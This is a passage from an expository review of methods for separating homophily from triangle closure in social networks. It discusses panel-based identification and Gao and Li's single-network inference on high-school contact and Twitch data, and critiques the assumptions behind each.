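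Longer distances are a better test, because the model has no term for anything beyond three steps. Adding the network terms raises the mean distance from 4.3 to 4.8, close to the real 4.9. This makes sense, because a link that closes a triangle leads to somebody who was already nearby, which leaves fewer links to connect distant parts of the school. The share of pairs with no path between them also moves towards the real figure, but only two fifths of the way. The network terms also raise the predicted number of students without friends from 40 to 51, but the school has 70.

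The spread in the number of friends falls between the two cases. The model has terms for how many friends the other student already has, but they make popular students slightly less attractive. The spread it produces is still close to the real one. This doesn't show whether the model can reproduce large hubs, because the best-connected student in the school has only 18 friends.

Mele's match on homophily and clustering is mostly of the weaker kind, because the payoffs include both similarity and common neighbours. So is Chandrasekhar and Jackson's match on triangles, because triangles have their own probability in the model. In all these models, hidden groups could lengthen distances just as a taste for common friends does, since both concentrate links among people who are already close. Predicting distances correctly is therefore evidence of local clusters, but not of a particular reason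 for them.

### Following the same pairs over time

Graham (2016), in *Homophily and Transitivity in Dynamic Network Formation*, proposed observing the same network several times, because if two people's similarity is constant, it can't explain why they link in one year and not in another. Dano and colleagues have since developed this into a method that works with four observations of one network.

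Suppose Ann and Bob are friends in exactly one of years 1 and 2, and not in year 0 or year 3. Carol becomes friends with both in year 1 and stays friends with them. Let $A$ stand for all the lasting factors that draw Ann and Bob together, including any similarity the data don't record. Having been friends the year before adds $\alpha$ to the log odds of friendship, and having had a common friend the year before adds $\beta$. The table gives the probability of what happens between Ann and Bob in each year.

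| | Friends in year 2 only | Friends in year 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{A}}$ | $\dfrac{e^{A}}{1+e^{A}}$ |
| Year 2 | $\dfrac{e^{A+\beta}}{1+e^{A+\beta}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{A+\alpha+\beta}}$ |
| Year 3 | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{A+\alpha+\beta}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{A+\beta}}$ |

The product of the first column divided by the product of the second is $e^{\beta}$. The similarity term $A$ cancels, however large it is. If $\beta$ is zero, the two histories are equally common. If $\beta$ is 1, friendship in year 2, after Carol has become a common friend, is 2.7 times as common as friendship in year 1.

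The comparison works only if the other links of Ann and Bob, and all the links of their contacts, are the same in years 1 and 2. A link between Ann and Bob also gives each of them a common friend with Carol, which could affect Carol's links, but under this condition those effects cancel too. Dano and colleagues therefore use only pairs, and small stars of pairs, that meet the condition.

Dano and colleagues tried the method on 56,156 people who published economics papers between 1996 and 1999. Total clustering was about 0.5 in each year. The estimate of $\beta$ was between −0.51 and −0.66, depending on which stars they included, so two people with a common co-author in one year were less likely to write a new joint paper in the next. They conclude that homophily is the main source of the clustering.

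That conclusion goes further than the data allow. A single team of three creates a triangle at once, as with König's inventors. If such teams are less likely than pairs to write another paper the following year, as Dano and colleagues suggest, $\beta$ can be negative for that reason alone. They doubt that the model captures how researchers choose collaborators. Their exercise, which they present as a "proof-of-concept", provides little evidence about friendship.

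The method also requires hidden similarity to stay the same, because repeated observation removes the effect of lasting similarity but not of new, unobserved opportunities to meet. Suppose Ann and Bob both met Carol in a choir they joined in year 1. The choir also brings Ann and Bob together, so they are more likely to be friends in year 2 whether or not they care about having Carol in common.

### High-school contacts and Twitch friendships

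The newest estimates again use single snapshots. In *Single-Network Finite-Sample Inference in Strategic Network Formation Models*, Gao and Li (2026) test whether common friends matter without assuming how people reached the observed network or which equilibrium they chose. They assume only that the network is pairwise stable, with friends able to share the gains from a link, and that each pair's random shock is independent of the other shocks and of the recorded traits.

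Any guess at the coefficients gives each pair an index, the value of their link before the shock. The pair links if the shock is no larger than the index. So for any number $c$, a linked pair whose index is at most $c$ must have a shock of at most $c$, and an unlinked pair whose index is at least $c$ must have a shock above $c$. Counting these pairs puts a lower and an upper limit on the share of shocks that are at most $c$. Gao and Li compare these limits with the assumed distribution of shocks, and reject the guess if the two conflict by more than chance allows. The guesses they don't reject form a 95% confidence set.

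One of Gao and Li's data sets covers 327 students in a French high school, who wore sensors that recorded face-to-face contact for a week. They count two students as linked if the sensors recorded them together in at least two 20-second intervals. They control for whether the students are in the same class and in the same type of class. Each common contact adds between 0.045 and 0.370 to the index. This range stays above zero when they require one or three intervals of contact instead, and also when they use friendships from a survey, though only 135 students returned it.

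The other data set covers friendships among Twitch streamers, split by language into six networks of 1,912 to 9,498 users. The estimates control for each user's number of views, in five bands, and whether the content is for mature audiences. All six intervals are above zero, with lower ends ranging from 0.10 per common friend among Portuguese-language streamers to 0.65 among English-language ones. Gao and Li conclude that triangle closure in these networks is not an artefact of homophily on the observed traits.

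"Observed" is an important qualification, and the test of a zero coefficient is less direct than it sounds. Gao and Li divide the pairs in each network into 45 cells, such as pairs with one student in each of two particular classes. If common friends have no effect, every pair in a cell has the same index. The test only checks whether the 45 shares of linked pairs fit a simple formula based on the controls, and doesn't use the number of common friends. It would therefore reject a zero coefficient even in a network with no triangles, if the shares matched those in the real network.

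In the high school, the formula allows just three shares: one for pairs in the same class, one for pairs in different classes of the same type, and one for all other pairs. The formula fails if one class is more sociable than another, or if two classes have neighbouring rooms. A positive coefficient on common contacts can then improve the fit, because classes with more links, whatever the cause of those links, also have more common contacts. On Twitch, the German network alone has about 45 million pairs, so even a slight error in how the formula treats popularity could be enough to reject a coefficient of zero.

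People in the same cell may also be similar in ways the controls miss. The high-school controls don't include sex, seating or groups of friends from earlier years. A conversation among three students also produces three contacts at once, much as a paper with three authors produces three coauthor links. The Twitch controls leave out which games people stream, and streamers of the same game have an obvious reason to befriend one another.

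Some people also have many links for reasons the controls miss, which gives them many common friends with other people. Gao and Li assume there are no such unrecorded differences between individuals. *Quantifying Triadic Closure in Multi-Edge Social Networks* (2019) partly addresses this concern for the high school. It used a different method to analyse contacts among 327 students in the French high school, and found significant triangle closure after accounting for shared classes and differences in students' numbers of contacts. It did not account for friendship groups inside a class.

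In Gao and Li's simulations, the confidence sets missed the true value more often than they should when the shocks were correlated within blocks of people, as they would be if hidden groups existed. Dano and colleagues' comparison could remove any similarity that lasted through the week of sensor readings, since the data can be divided into days. But it needs pairs whose surroundings stay the same between days, and these would be rare among students who average 25 contacts each.
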